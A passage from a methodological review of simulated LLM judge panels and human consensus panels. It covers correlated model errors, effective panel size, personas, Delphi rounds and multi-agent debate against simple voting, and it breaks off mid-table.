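In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more, but some pairs with no publicly stated link also gave nearly identical wrong answers. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Even after allowing for company and architecture, more accurate models shared more of their errors.

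*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli calculated for independent voters with the same individual error patterns. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

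The answer key in that test was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel did no better on a test with fixed answers, where it was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the sentence tasks. This estimate is probably too high, because it uses labels drawn at random from the pooled responses, which ignores any habits that particular annotators share, and because the humans' own majority was the answer key. Members of human panels share errors too, as the surgeons' ratings of surgery suggest. No one has made the same measurement on a guideline panel with the same members throughout, so the size of the human advantage there is unknown.

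Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one test. Their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five much smaller models, each with two styles of prompt, had an error correlation of only 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

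That is not a good reason to prefer the ten small judges. On the questions that both groups answered, the majority of the three large models was right 93% of the time and the majority of the ten small ones 60%, counting ties as wrong. Effective size measures how much members add to each other, so a panel of inaccurate judges can still have a large one. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six large ones, the effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority beat the three large models on a safety test (71% against 68%) but did worse on the first test (91.5% against 93.3%).

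It isn't clear why better models share more errors. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models had found each question, the correlation between large models stayed the same on one test and fell only slightly on the other. This counts against the explanation that better models no longer make easy, accidental mistakes and miss only the questions that mislead everyone.

Ignoring the correlation between judges' votes can create an aggregation artifact. Ten judges who vote on 100 questions produce 1,000 votes, but these are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. In 28% of the samples that Hossain and colleagues drew from one category of questions, a statistical test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between two systems, while a test that counted each question once did not. Readers who are told that "nine out of ten members" of a simulated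 panel agreed could likewise mistake the nine votes for independent evidence.

### Personas, models or evidence

A designer can vary each panel member's persona, its underlying model or the evidence it sees. Personas are the easiest to vary, but direct measurements suggest that they add the least independence.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, ran three personas on GPT-5.5 Chat to check whether a text supported a claim. A skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepted paraphrases and reasonable inferences, and a domain expert checked names, quantities and coverage. Across six datasets, their errors correlated at 0.52 between the skeptic and the advocate, 0.65 between the skeptic and the expert, and 0.86 between the advocate and the expert. By the formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. The personas read each other's arguments before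 giving their final verdicts, which may explain part of the correlation.

Better-written personas did not solve the problem. Ji tested seven rewritten versions of the prompts on 120 new items. The best version raised accuracy from 53% to 59%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of versions tried. Every other version, including the original, also missed the 49 items that the best one missed.

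Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, had one model play several medical specialists diagnosing difficult cases. They report that the personas made the agents' errors measurably less correlated, but acknowledge that running every agent on the same model remains a problem. In *MARS* (2025), telling reviewer agents to be conservative or aggressive improved accuracy on only one test, and only marginally, partly because the aggressive reviewers found fault with correct answers.

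How a designer writes the personas has some effect on how independent they are. In Ji's data, the skeptic, who had a different standard of proof, correlated less with the advocate than the domain expert did. On one set of claims from Wikipedia, the correlation between skeptic and advocate fell to 0.29. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) compared two sets of personas on judging which stories resemble each other. Errors correlated at 0.39 in the set with more distinct outlooks and at 0.46 in the other. These results suggest that an instruction about how to weigh evidence makes members more independent than a job title does, though two studies on other tasks are weak support for a rule about guideline panels.

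Changing the model usually adds more independence than changing the prompt. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, that checked labels for online shopping. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but it still beat every individual judge.

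| Panel | What differs between members | Members | Average error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji | Persona | 3 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, large models | Model and company | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | Model, and usually company | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | Model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | Model and prompt style | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

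The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee that they will judge differently. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company correlated only slightly more than other pairs, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' data, judges from the same family shared more errors on one dataset and slightly fewer on another. Using different prompt styles made no difference on the main test.

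A designer therefore has to measure the overlap, and reading the answers is a poor way to do it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then checked which pairs failed together on ten separate benchmarks. Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning failed together just as often. A measure based on file compression was a better predictor. If a program can compress two models' answers much more tightly together than separately, the answers share patterns of wording and order. After a correction for how often each character appears, the most distinct pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was modest, and the study compared models rather than personas, but it is a reason to be cautious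 about treating a simulated economist and a simulated nurse as independent because they sound different.

Of the ways to make members more independent, giving them different evidence has the strongest argument behind it but has been tested the least. Agents that share a model and a set of documents can point out details the others overlooked, but they can't bring in a source that none of them received. Ji proposes giving each agent separate searches or tools but hasn't tried it. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports a small related test in which one model classified speakers at city council meetings from three different inputs. The majority answer was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best single version. The inputs differed in their worked examples and surrounding context, so this is weak evidence about the effect of adding new facts.

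Human panels get some of this variety without planning it. The patient on the Canadian irritable bowel panel knew how people understand a prescription for antibiotics, which was not in the evidence review. A simulated panel could imitate this by giving the patient agent extra material, such as interviews with real patients, on top of the shared review. Splitting the review between agents would be risky, since an agent that has seen only the trials on halos can't weigh halos against the benefit of doing without glasses.

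### How faithfully a persona represents people

Even a panel with independent errors can misrepresent the people it simulates. A common failure is flattening, in which simulated members of a group differ from each other less than real members do.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) directly compares models with people in coordination games. The researchers drew 50 human participants at random and built personas from their gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education. The personas made the models behave more like people. But in the version of the game where players had to diverge from each other, the models were still much less successful than people.

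Experts are harder to imitate than the general public because there are fewer of them and they draw on experience that they may never have written down. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could imitate staff of security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computers for attacks. Six professionals answered a survey about their use of AI. Six models then answered it ten times each, using personas that matched the professionals' jobs and backgrounds. The professionals often disagreed with each other, but the models tended to give moderate answers and generic best practice whichever persona they had, and they rarely matched the individual they were meant to imitate.

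Six people are too few to show how much experts vary, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are old. The prompt also had each model write all six experts' answers together, which may have made the answers more alike. The other two parts of the study don't rely on such a small sample. In one, the models had to reproduce the overall results of a survey of 20 practitioners. Each model gave nearly the same distribution of answers in all ten runs, but most models' distributions were far from the human one on a measure that penalizes errors about rare answers. In the other, the models simulated an industry survey for most years from 2017 to 2025, and their answers did not follow the changes in the real answers.

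If a simulated panel gives the same result when rerun, that shows the panel is stable, but it is no evidence that the panel resembles real people. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend such simulations for trying out questionnaires and suggesting hypotheses, but not for replacing experts.

The result can also depend on how the prompt conveys the persona. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared stating a person's background explicitly, implying it through a name, and implying it through an earlier conversation. Overall, the first two methods produced responses more similar to each other than to those from the third. Two developers simulating the same kind of patient could therefore get different perspectives if their prompts convey the persona differently.

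### Covering the views or matching their shares

Suppose 5% of the patients who need cataract surgery drive at night for a living. A ten-person panel meant to cover the reasonable views should include one of them, because that patient will raise the problem of halos. If the panel is meant to match the population, that view should get only 5% of the weight. A designer who builds the first kind of panel and then takes a vote gives the night driver 10% of the votes, which is an artifact of the panel's size.

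When the goal is coverage, one member who thinks of the right point may be enough, and correlated errors do less harm. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a benchmark question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Some of those correct answers must have been luck, since a multiple-choice question has few options, and no vote could identify which model was right. But a panel that only has to show a human reader every serious possibility can benefit from the range of answers.

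In Coburn and colleagues' study, a panel of simulated medical specialists found more of the correct diagnoses than a single agent did, even though the specialists all ran on the same model. The share found rose by 4 to 12 percentage points with every model tested except the smallest. Each specialist proposed a list of diagnoses, and the panel merged the lists before debating them, so it considered an unusual diagnosis even if only one specialist had proposed it. The panel did worse on the easiest cases because it also added more wrong diagnoses.

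A designer can also search for personas that produce more varied answers. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, 2026) compared selecting personas from an existing pool with generating new ones. It also compared aiming for even coverage with pushing toward the extremes. A method that evolved new personas over repeated rounds made answers to a creativity test 79% more diverse than a prompt with no persona. For a guideline, someone still has to check that patients or clinicians hold the views such a search turns up, because it is easy to increase diversity by adding positions nobody would defend.

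Matching shares requires data on the population. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) matches shares without trying to make each persona resemble a particular person. Its method first generates a large pool of personas from a bank of attributes, such as political ideology and cognitive biases. It measures how widely the personas' answers spread on each survey question, using the normalized entropy −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ / log₂ *K*, where *p*ₖ is the share choosing option *k* out of *K*. The score is 0 when all personas agree and 1 when they divide evenly among the options. The method then generates more personas of the kinds that add spread, and writes new ones for questions on which nearly all personas still agree.

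The second stage gives each persona a weight, chosen to minimize the squared gap between the panel's weighted answers and the real survey results, plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, which leaves a small panel. Across 14 waves of the American Trends Panel, a large US survey, the average squared error on questions held back from the fitting was 0.014. If the errors are in shares of respondents, the typical miss is about 12 percentage points, which is accurate enough for a rough picture of opinion but not for telling which of two close answers is more common. The method cost about 80 cents per survey.

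The method works around flattening by adjusting the weights, so no single persona needs to be realistic. But a persona may get a large weight because its answers happen to fit the data, and its reasons need not be those of any real group. If there is a survey of cataract patients to fit it to, the weighted panel could help estimate how many would accept halos, but it would be a poor way to explain why. Wang and colleagues tested the method on new questions from the same surveys, and a guideline on a new treatment might be much further from anything in the data.

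Effective panel size helps little with either aim on questions of values, because it depends on errors and there is no correct number of halos to accept. Two patient agents that give opposite answers may both represent real patients well. For such questions, a designer needs to compare the panel with what patients say they want, and no calculation from the agents' answers alone can replace that.

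### Who decides who gets a seat

In the projects described, the people affected by the answer had little say in which perspectives were included. In Lin and colleagues' system, the developers and users choose the personas. In Coburn and colleagues' system, the model reads the case and selects five specialists. This is convenient, but a model that overlooks a disease may also leave out the specialist who would have thought of it. Wang and colleagues start with attributes listed by researchers, let a model suggest others, and set the weights from survey data. This makes the weights less arbitrary, though someone still chose the survey and the population.

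Murphy and colleagues advise that a human panel should reflect the full range of key characteristics of the population it is meant to influence, and that its selection should be seen to be unbiased. Choosing clinicians because they know the organizers looks biased even if the clinicians have sound judgment. A developer who writes all the personas alone has a similar problem. A professional society or patient group can complain if it gets no seat on a human panel, but outsiders may never learn which personas a developer considered and left out.

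Part of the remedy is to publish the personas and the reasons for choosing them, and to let patient groups and professions propose others before the panel runs. Another part is to rerun the panel without each persona in turn, which is easy when the panel is simulated. When Kohli did this with nine judges, six of the removals made the majority more accurate, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Accuracy can't be measured on a question of values, but the reruns still show which personas the answer depends on. If removing the commissioner changes the recommendation from "consider" to "offer", the original recommendation depends on cost, and readers who weigh cost differently need to know that.

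## Repeated rating rounds in human panels

After panel members have rated every scenario in private, the Delphi method, the nominal group technique and the RAND/UCLA method all have them rate again instead of just taking the medians. The theory is that people who learn what their colleagues think will catch their own mistakes. Second ratings usually lie closer together than first ones, but there is much less evidence that they are better.

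### What passes between rounds

Carpenter and colleagues describe the English experiment on back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome, in which members saw their own first ratings and the distribution of the whole group's ratings before they rated again. The groups that met also discussed the reasons for their differences, while the groups that worked by mail saw only the ratings.

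Feedback can contain members' positions, their reasons or both. Positions may appear as a median, a range, a bar chart or the percentage of members who agree. Members can give their reasons in discussion, or in written comments that the organizers summarize and circulate. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for groups that decide which outcomes clinical trials should measure, suggests the written method.

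Psychologists distinguish two ways such feedback can change a judgment. Informational influence works through facts and arguments. For example, a member of the cataract panel might lower a rating after a colleague points out that few patients in the trials drove at night. Normative influence works through social pressure. The same member might lower the rating because everyone else's was lower and disagreeing alone is uncomfortable.

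Feedback that consists only of medians favors normative influence. Murphy and colleagues conclude that when a Delphi panel converges after seeing only numbers, its members are probably being swayed by each other's positions, since nobody has offered an argument. A colleague's position can be evidence too. If eight competent people rate a treatment 7 and you rate it 3, you may well have missed something. But the median doesn't show what you missed, or whether the other eight all made the same mistake. And if you had a good reason for your 3, the others won't learn it from a median.

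In most experiments, arguments change opinions more than positions stated without reasons, but this depends on the question. Kaplan and Miller had mock juries award two kinds of damages. Informational influence, which comes from facts and arguments, was greater when jurors set compensation for documented losses. Normative influence, which is the pressure to conform, was greater when they decided how much to punish the defendant. Deciding how many extra halos are worth accepting is more like setting a punishment than adding up losses. Social pressure may therefore be strongest on questions where a panel has no correct answer to check against.

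Discussion doesn't guarantee that members will share useful information, either. Stasser and colleagues gave members of a group different facts about candidates for president of a student organization. Facts that everyone had were more likely to come up than facts that only one person had. A panel whose members have all read the same literature review may spend much of its meeting on things they all know. Kaplan suggests that discussion can still change their minds, because each reader overlooks or misunderstands different parts of the review.

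### The pull toward the median

Carpenter and colleagues found that the distance between a member's rating and the group's first median best predicted how much the member changed that rating. For each point of distance, the next rating moved about 0.3 points toward the median. Members with more extreme views moved proportionally less.

Suppose five members rate a treatment 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, so two consider it inappropriate and two consider it appropriate. The median is 5. In each new round, this pull multiplies every rating's distance from the median by 0.7, although nobody has learned anything. The ratings become 2.9, 3.6, 5, 6.4 and 7.1 after one round, and 3.53, 4.02, 5, 5.98 and 6.47 after two. Rounded to the nearest whole point, they are now 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6, and the panel counts as agreeing that the treatment is "equivocal", RAND's label for agreement in the middle of the scale.

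This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it applies the pull twice, although Carpenter and colleagues measured it only once, and it ignores the other terms in their model. For example, ratings drifted in favor of treatment by about 0.4 points for the model's baseline type of member. Individual ratings also varied around the model's predictions by about a point.

The median stays at 5 throughout the example because members who move only part of the way toward the median stay on the same side of it. In a panel with an odd number of members, such moves can't change the median, however unequal they are. They affect only how united the panel looks. When a panel's median does change between rounds, the cause must be something else, such as a new argument, a second look at the evidence, or chance.

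Some of the pull may come from chance rather than influence. A member who gave an unusually high rating the first time will tend to give a lower one the next time, with or without feedback, because part of the first rating was chance. Carpenter and colleagues note that a pull of 0.3 fits a correlation of about 0.7 between first and second ratings. If ratings were only that repeatable, the same pull would appear even if nobody looked at the group's answers. Members were reminded of their own first ratings, which probably reduced these random changes. But no group in the experiment rated twice without feedback, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

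Other panels converged by a similar amount. Murphy and colleagues list 13 sets of ratings from panels that rated before and after a meeting. The average distance from the median fell in all 13, by 9% (surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm) to 40% (endoscopy, and the chiropractors' ratings of spinal manipulation). A pull of 0.3 on its own would reduce that distance by 30%. The effect on the number of scenarios panelists agreed on varied much more. The chiropractors agreed on 27% of scenarios before the meeting and 63% after, while agreement on a panel that rated coronary angiography rose only from 38% to 40%.

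### Why members change their ratings

Researchers can also ask members why they changed their ratings. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) did this with patients and health professionals in three surveys, reported in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*. The surveys were meant to decide which outcomes every trial on anal, stomach or prostate cancer should measure. Members rated each outcome's importance from 1 to 9, saw how each group had rated it, and rated it again. The researchers could classify 2,068 of the reasons members gave for changing their ratings.

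The most common reason was having had time to reflect (23%). Next came what Fish and colleagues call vicarious thinking, or trying to see an outcome's importance from someone else's point of view (21%). About two-thirds of these reasons, or 14% of all reasons, mentioned other people's scores. Another 8% came from personal experience, almost always a patient's, such as their condition improving or worsening since the first round. Only 3% were about correcting an error or having understood the question differently the first time.

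Members seem more thoughtful in these answers than the word "conformity" suggests. Professionals who changed a score after seeing that patients cared more about an outcome had learned something relevant, even though they saw only numbers. But people don't always notice social pressure or like to admit it, and many members who changed a score gave no reason.

In *Consensus in the Delphi method*, Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020) studied what panel members did rather than what they said, using more than 107,000 pairs of ratings from five Delphi studies, each with a different mental health profession. Members judged whether each of 160 to 184 categories of functioning was relevant to assessing or treating people with schizophrenia. Before the last round, members saw their own previous answers and the percentage of the panel that had called each category relevant.

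Only 11% of the answers changed. Support usually rose for categories that at least 75% of the panel had called relevant, and usually fell for the others. Barrios and colleagues interpret this as members following only strong majorities. Another possible explanation is that members knew from the instructions that the final list should be as short as possible, so they may have seen a category with 60% support as a good one to cut. For categories that started below 50%, falling support means that the panel was moving closer to agreement that they were irrelevant. Because all members saw the percentages, the study can't show how many would have changed their answers without seeing them.

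Whatever the reason, the last round moved categories away from the 75% mark, which is also the typical cutoff for consensus in Delphi studies. Borderline categories became clear inclusions or exclusions. A reader who sees only the final percentages would overestimate how sure the experts were before they knew each other's views.

It may matter less whose ratings members see. In *Three nested RCTs of dual or single stakeholder feedback within Delphi surveys*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned patients and health professionals to see either their own group's ratings or both groups' ratings separately. This made no difference to how often members changed a rating or how far they moved it. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) report that patients and professionals who had seen both groups' ratings agreed more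 closely in the end, but that another randomized study did not confirm this. Separate summaries also have an advantage that doesn't depend on how members react. As *The COMET Handbook* points out, a pooled summary hides any disagreement between the groups, and the result then depends on how many members each group has.

### Meeting in person or working by mail

If ratings shared without reasons encourage conformity, a panel that meets and exchanges reasons should do better than one that works by mail. Hutchings, Raine and colleagues tested this in *A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (2006). They compared the English experiment's four mail-only (Delphi) groups with four of the groups that met (nominal groups), with 213 participants in all.

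The nominal groups reached closer consensus than the Delphi groups and rated cognitive behavioral therapy and antidepressants more favorably. The two methods showed no overall difference in how well their ratings agreed with the research evidence, but a moderate advantage for either method remains possible (odds ratio 1.13, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.61). The closer consensus is also weaker evidence that discussion brings people into agreement than it seems, because the nominal groups were already closer in the first round, when everyone rated alone and by mail.

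The largest difference was in reliability, measured by kappa, which is 1 when two sets of judgments match perfectly and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. The Delphi groups scored 0.88 and 0.89, and the nominal groups 0.41 and 0.65. One explanation is that discussions go differently depending on who speaks up and which arguments come first.

Another explanation is group size, since about 42 people finished in each Delphi group and about 11 in each nominal group. If individual members' ratings correlated at 0.1, the Spearman–Brown formula would give a group of 11 a reliability of 0.55 and a group of 42 a reliability of 0.82. Kappa is a different measure, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that much of the gap could appear even if discussion had no effect on reliability. The study's result therefore doesn't show that a mail panel of 11 would be more reliable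 than a meeting of 11, though an advantage of mail panels is that they can be large at little cost. Hutchings and colleagues suggest a hybrid that keeps the reliability of Delphi and also lets members find out why they disagree.

Heselmans, Aertgeerts and colleagues (2013), in *Human Computation as a New Method for Evidence-Based Knowledge Transfer*, randomly assigned 120 nursing and obstetrics students to groups of eight, which answered four questions about treating low back pain. Eight groups used a web-based game in which each student answered alongside an anonymous partner. If the two disagreed, both saw the research evidence and each other's answer, and could revise their own once. Students then saw the whole group's answers and gave a final answer alone. Students in the other seven groups met in person, talked in pairs and then as a whole group with a moderator, and also gave their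 final answers alone.

Agreement with the evidence improved in both kinds of group, and somewhat more in the web-based groups, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Neither were the differences in how much the members came to agree with each other. Heselmans and colleagues still conclude that the web-based method did better on questions where the evidence was controversial, but a study of 15 small groups of students can't establish that.

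In meetings recorded by a hidden camera, students appealed to clinical judgment or preference in 48% of their 369 arguments and explicitly to the evidence in only 6%. Yet 89% of the same students said afterwards that the level of evidence had been important to their decisions. They were taking a course in evidence-based health care at the time and had the evidence in front of them, so providing research findings clearly doesn't ensure that a meeting will focus on them. Experienced panelists might argue differently.

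### When discussion makes a panel more extreme

Discussion tends to make like-minded groups more extreme, an effect psychologists call group polarization. In a panel of surgeons who mostly favor an operation, ratings of 6 and 7 might become 7 and 8. The members converge on a more extreme rating than most of them started with, and the median shifts too.

A likelier explanation than conformity alone is that people mainly offer arguments for their own position. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments then point that way, and members hear new reasons for what they already believed. In experiments, opinions shifted more when members heard arguments without learning each other's preferences than when they learned the preferences without hearing arguments. Adding reasons to median-only feedback therefore doesn't fully fix its weaknesses. Written comments from Delphi panel members who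 nearly all agree may polarize the panel even if it never meets.

It is unclear how often this happens in guideline panels. In Scott and Black's gallbladder study, the surgeons' panel and the mixed panel moved further apart between rounds, as expected under polarization. In the English experiment, however, group ratings showed a slight tendency to move toward the middle of the scale.

### Agreement with and without evidence

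If a panel converges because its members have come to understand the evidence better, agreement should grow most where the evidence is good. Lomas, Anderson and colleagues tested this at a Canadian consensus conference on cesarean birth (*The role of evidence in the consensus process*, 1988). Ten panelists read literature reviews and rated 224 scenarios on whether a cesarean was appropriate, then rated them again after the conference.

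Murphy and colleagues report that, for scenarios with good research evidence, the share on which the panel agreed at least partly rose from 85% before the conference to 97% afterwards. For scenarios without good evidence, it rose from 30% to 38%. Agreement improved in 71% of the scenarios with good evidence, but in only 24% of the others. Lomas and colleagues concluded that the process was sensitive to good evidence.

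The panel finished in agreement on 31 of the 32 scenarios with good evidence and on about 73 of the 192 without it. Because most scenarios lacked good evidence, about 70% of the panel's agreements rested on something other than good evidence, such as shared training or habit, and a reader who assumed that agreement meant research supported the recommendation would have been wrong more often than right.

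### Do more rounds give better answers?

Murphy and colleagues found clear evidence that two or more rounds produce some convergence, but no clear evidence that they make the group's decision more accurate. Even when accuracy does improve, it is hard to credit the feedback, as an experiment by Parente and colleagues shows. They asked people to predict whether and when certain events would happen. Some people answered once and others twice, and some in each group saw feedback on what others thought. Neither answering twice nor seeing feedback improved predictions of whether an event would happen. Answering twice improved predictions of when it would happen, but seeing feedback did not.

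This fits the reasons that Fish and colleagues collected, in which time to reflect came first. If the second look itself helps, organizers could keep that benefit and avoid the conformity by having members rate twice in private before anyone sees the group's answers.

Showing panel members each other's reasons has slightly better support than showing them each other's numbers. In three of four studies that Murphy and colleagues cite, groups became a little more accurate when members saw reasons as well as ratings. In the fourth, they became less accurate. Barrios and colleagues cite an experiment by Rowe and Wright in which people changed their opinions less after seeing arguments than after seeing statistics. So a panel that exchanges reasons may converge less than one that exchanges medians, and an organizer who judges the process by convergence would choose the wrong kind of feedback.

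Other experiments compared whole methods on tasks such as forecasting, estimating probabilities and answering factual questions. Murphy and colleagues found nine that compared Delphi with informal discussion. Four favored Delphi, three showed no difference, one favored discussion, and one favored Delphi for groups of six but not for groups of three. But Delphi also differs from informal discussion in being anonymous and in how it combines answers, so these results can't show what the extra rounds contribute.

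Convergence can also look like improvement when the panel's answer hasn't changed. Suppose the correct rating in the five-member example was 7. The members' average error falls from 2.4 points to 2.0 after two rounds, so a researcher who scored them individually would report progress. But the panel's median is still 5, which is 2 points too low, and the member who was right at the start has moved from 7 to 6.

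The newer studies of feedback by Barrios, Fish, Brookes and their colleagues measured changes in ratings and agreement on questions that have no known correct answer, so the claim that more rounds give better answers remains unproven. A second round can be worthwhile for other reasons, such as letting specialists see what patients care about, but how much the panel agrees at the end is a poor measure of whether the round worked.

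### When to stop, and who is left

If agreement tends to grow with each round, the amount of agreement a panel reports depends partly on when it stops. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* advises organizers to set the stopping conditions before collecting data, to avoid arbitrary decisions along the way. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, more than 70% of Delphi studies run for a preset number of rounds instead of continuing until they reach consensus. The same review warns that if the rounds go on indefinitely, frustrated members may agree just to end them.

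Some organizers stop when the answers are stable. *Development of a Core Set of Nursing-Sensitive Patient Outcomes*, a Delphi study on intensive care, ended after two rounds because the medians had not changed and the spread of ratings had stayed the same or narrowed. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting members' time, but stable answers can result from conformity as well as considered agreement. The five-member example would pass this stability test after one round, since its median stays at 5 while the spread narrows.

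Members also drop out between rounds, which can raise agreement without anyone changing their mind. In the surveys that Fish and colleagues studied, between 9% and 31% of first-round participants did not complete the second round. In Barrios and colleagues' five studies, 628 of the 777 people who completed the first round went on to finish. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave, so the final results overstate the consensus.

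Suppose 70 of 100 members support a recommendation in the first round, and then 12 opponents and 8 supporters leave. Of the remaining 80 members, 62 are supporters, or 77.5%. The recommendation now passes a 75% threshold even though no remaining member changed their answer. If supporters and opponents had left in proportion to their numbers, support would have stayed at 70%.

Readers of published reports can rarely check for this. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, a comparison of surveys and Delphi studies, notes that researchers seldom report such changes in membership openly. The organizers can check easily, because they already have everyone's first ratings and can recalculate the first-round result using only the people who finished. In the example, first-round support among those people would also be 77.5%, so the whole increase came from people leaving.

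## Repeated rounds among model agents

Model agents that read each other's answers converge, as human panelists do, but often much faster. The human panelists moved about 0.3 points toward the median for each point they were away from it. Agents are easier to study than people because a researcher can rerun the same group with the other agents' answers hidden or replaced with random ones. This separates the effect of reading other answers from the effect of answering a second time.

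### One debate, step by step

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested a common form of multi-agent debate. Suppose five copies of one model use it to answer a multiple-choice question from a medical exam. A program sends each copy the question separately. Random sampling leads the copies to different answers, perhaps three for A, one for B and one for C. Each reply gives its reasoning and ends with the chosen option in a fixed format so the program can find it.

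The program then gives each agent a new prompt containing the question, the agent's own reply, the other four agents' full replies without names, and an instruction to use the opinions "carefully as additional advice" and give a revised answer. All five revise at the same time, so none sees a new answer before the next round. If the agent that chose B switches to A, A has four votes, whether the agent switched because the argument for A is better or only because A had three supporters. After a fixed number of rounds, the program counts the latest answers and selects the most common one.

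This is closer to the nominal group technique than to Delphi, because the agents read each other's reasons rather than only a summary of positions. No agent can talk over the others, and there is no facilitator. Each agent reads what all the others write, a layout researchers call decentralized. In a sparse layout, each agent reads only some of the others.

### Counting the votes before the debate

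Choi and colleagues also counted the votes before any agent had seen another's answer, to find out what the debate adds. They tested five agents on seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, school math, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of everyday reasoning, and judging which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and less harmful. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single agent averaged 72% accuracy, a vote without debate averaged 76.9%, and the best of nine debate settings averaged 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, voting also beat debate, 72.4% to 69.9%. Longer debates tended to do worse. The decentralized Qwen agents averaged 73.8% after two rounds, 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five.

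The Qwen result depends heavily on one task, arithmetic. On its 100 questions, the vote was right 99% of the time and the best debate setting was right 76% of the time. Without that task, both average about 73%. With Llama, voting stays about two points ahead even without arithmetic. Choi and colleagues also tested three GPT-4 agents on four of the tasks, and debate changed their scores by at most about 1.5 points in either direction. These experiments are therefore good evidence that debate adds little to a vote, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

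Of the seven tasks, choosing the more helpful and less harmful response is the closest to a value judgment, and some debate settings scored slightly above voting on it. With Qwen, voting matched the human label on 48.7% of 300 pairs and decentralized debate on 49.7% to 50.7%, a difference of at most six pairs. Random guessing would score 50%. With Llama, the best debate setting scored 54.0% and voting 49.7%, but with GPT-4, voting scored higher. The task therefore gives no good reason to prefer either method for questions of value.

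Personas helped debate a little on one test. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents roles such as doctor, psychologist, mathematician and programmer, the agents got 84.2% of the medical questions right by debating and 82.4% by voting, a difference of five questions. On school math, agents with a similar mix of roles did better by voting (93.7%) than in any debate (89.0% at best).

The method of extracting answers can matter more than whether the agents debate. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to the school math questions with an earlier project's method, debate appeared to beat voting, 75.3% to 67.0%. With the fixed answer format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. The earlier method marked some correct replies as wrong because it could not find the answer in them. This aggregation artifact may explain part of the advantage that earlier researchers reported for debate.

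### Why belief may not improve

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Suppose there are two answers, and an agent has a count of 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one. Its probability of giving the right answer, which they call its belief, is 3/5, or 0.6. After each round, the agent adds the answers it has just seen, including its own, to its counts. If all five agents have a belief of 0.6, the expected result is 3 right answers and 2 wrong ones. The agent's counts would then be 6 and 4, so its belief would still be 0.6.

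The same holds for any numbers. If an agent's counts total *S* and its belief is *p*, its count for the right answer is *Sp*. Seeing *N* answers from agents with the same belief adds *Np* to that count on average, so the expected new belief is

(*Sp* + *Np*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*

Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. The gambler can win or lose on any night, and a single debate can likewise go either way:

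| Right answers among the five | Probability | New counts | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | (3, 7) | 0.3 |
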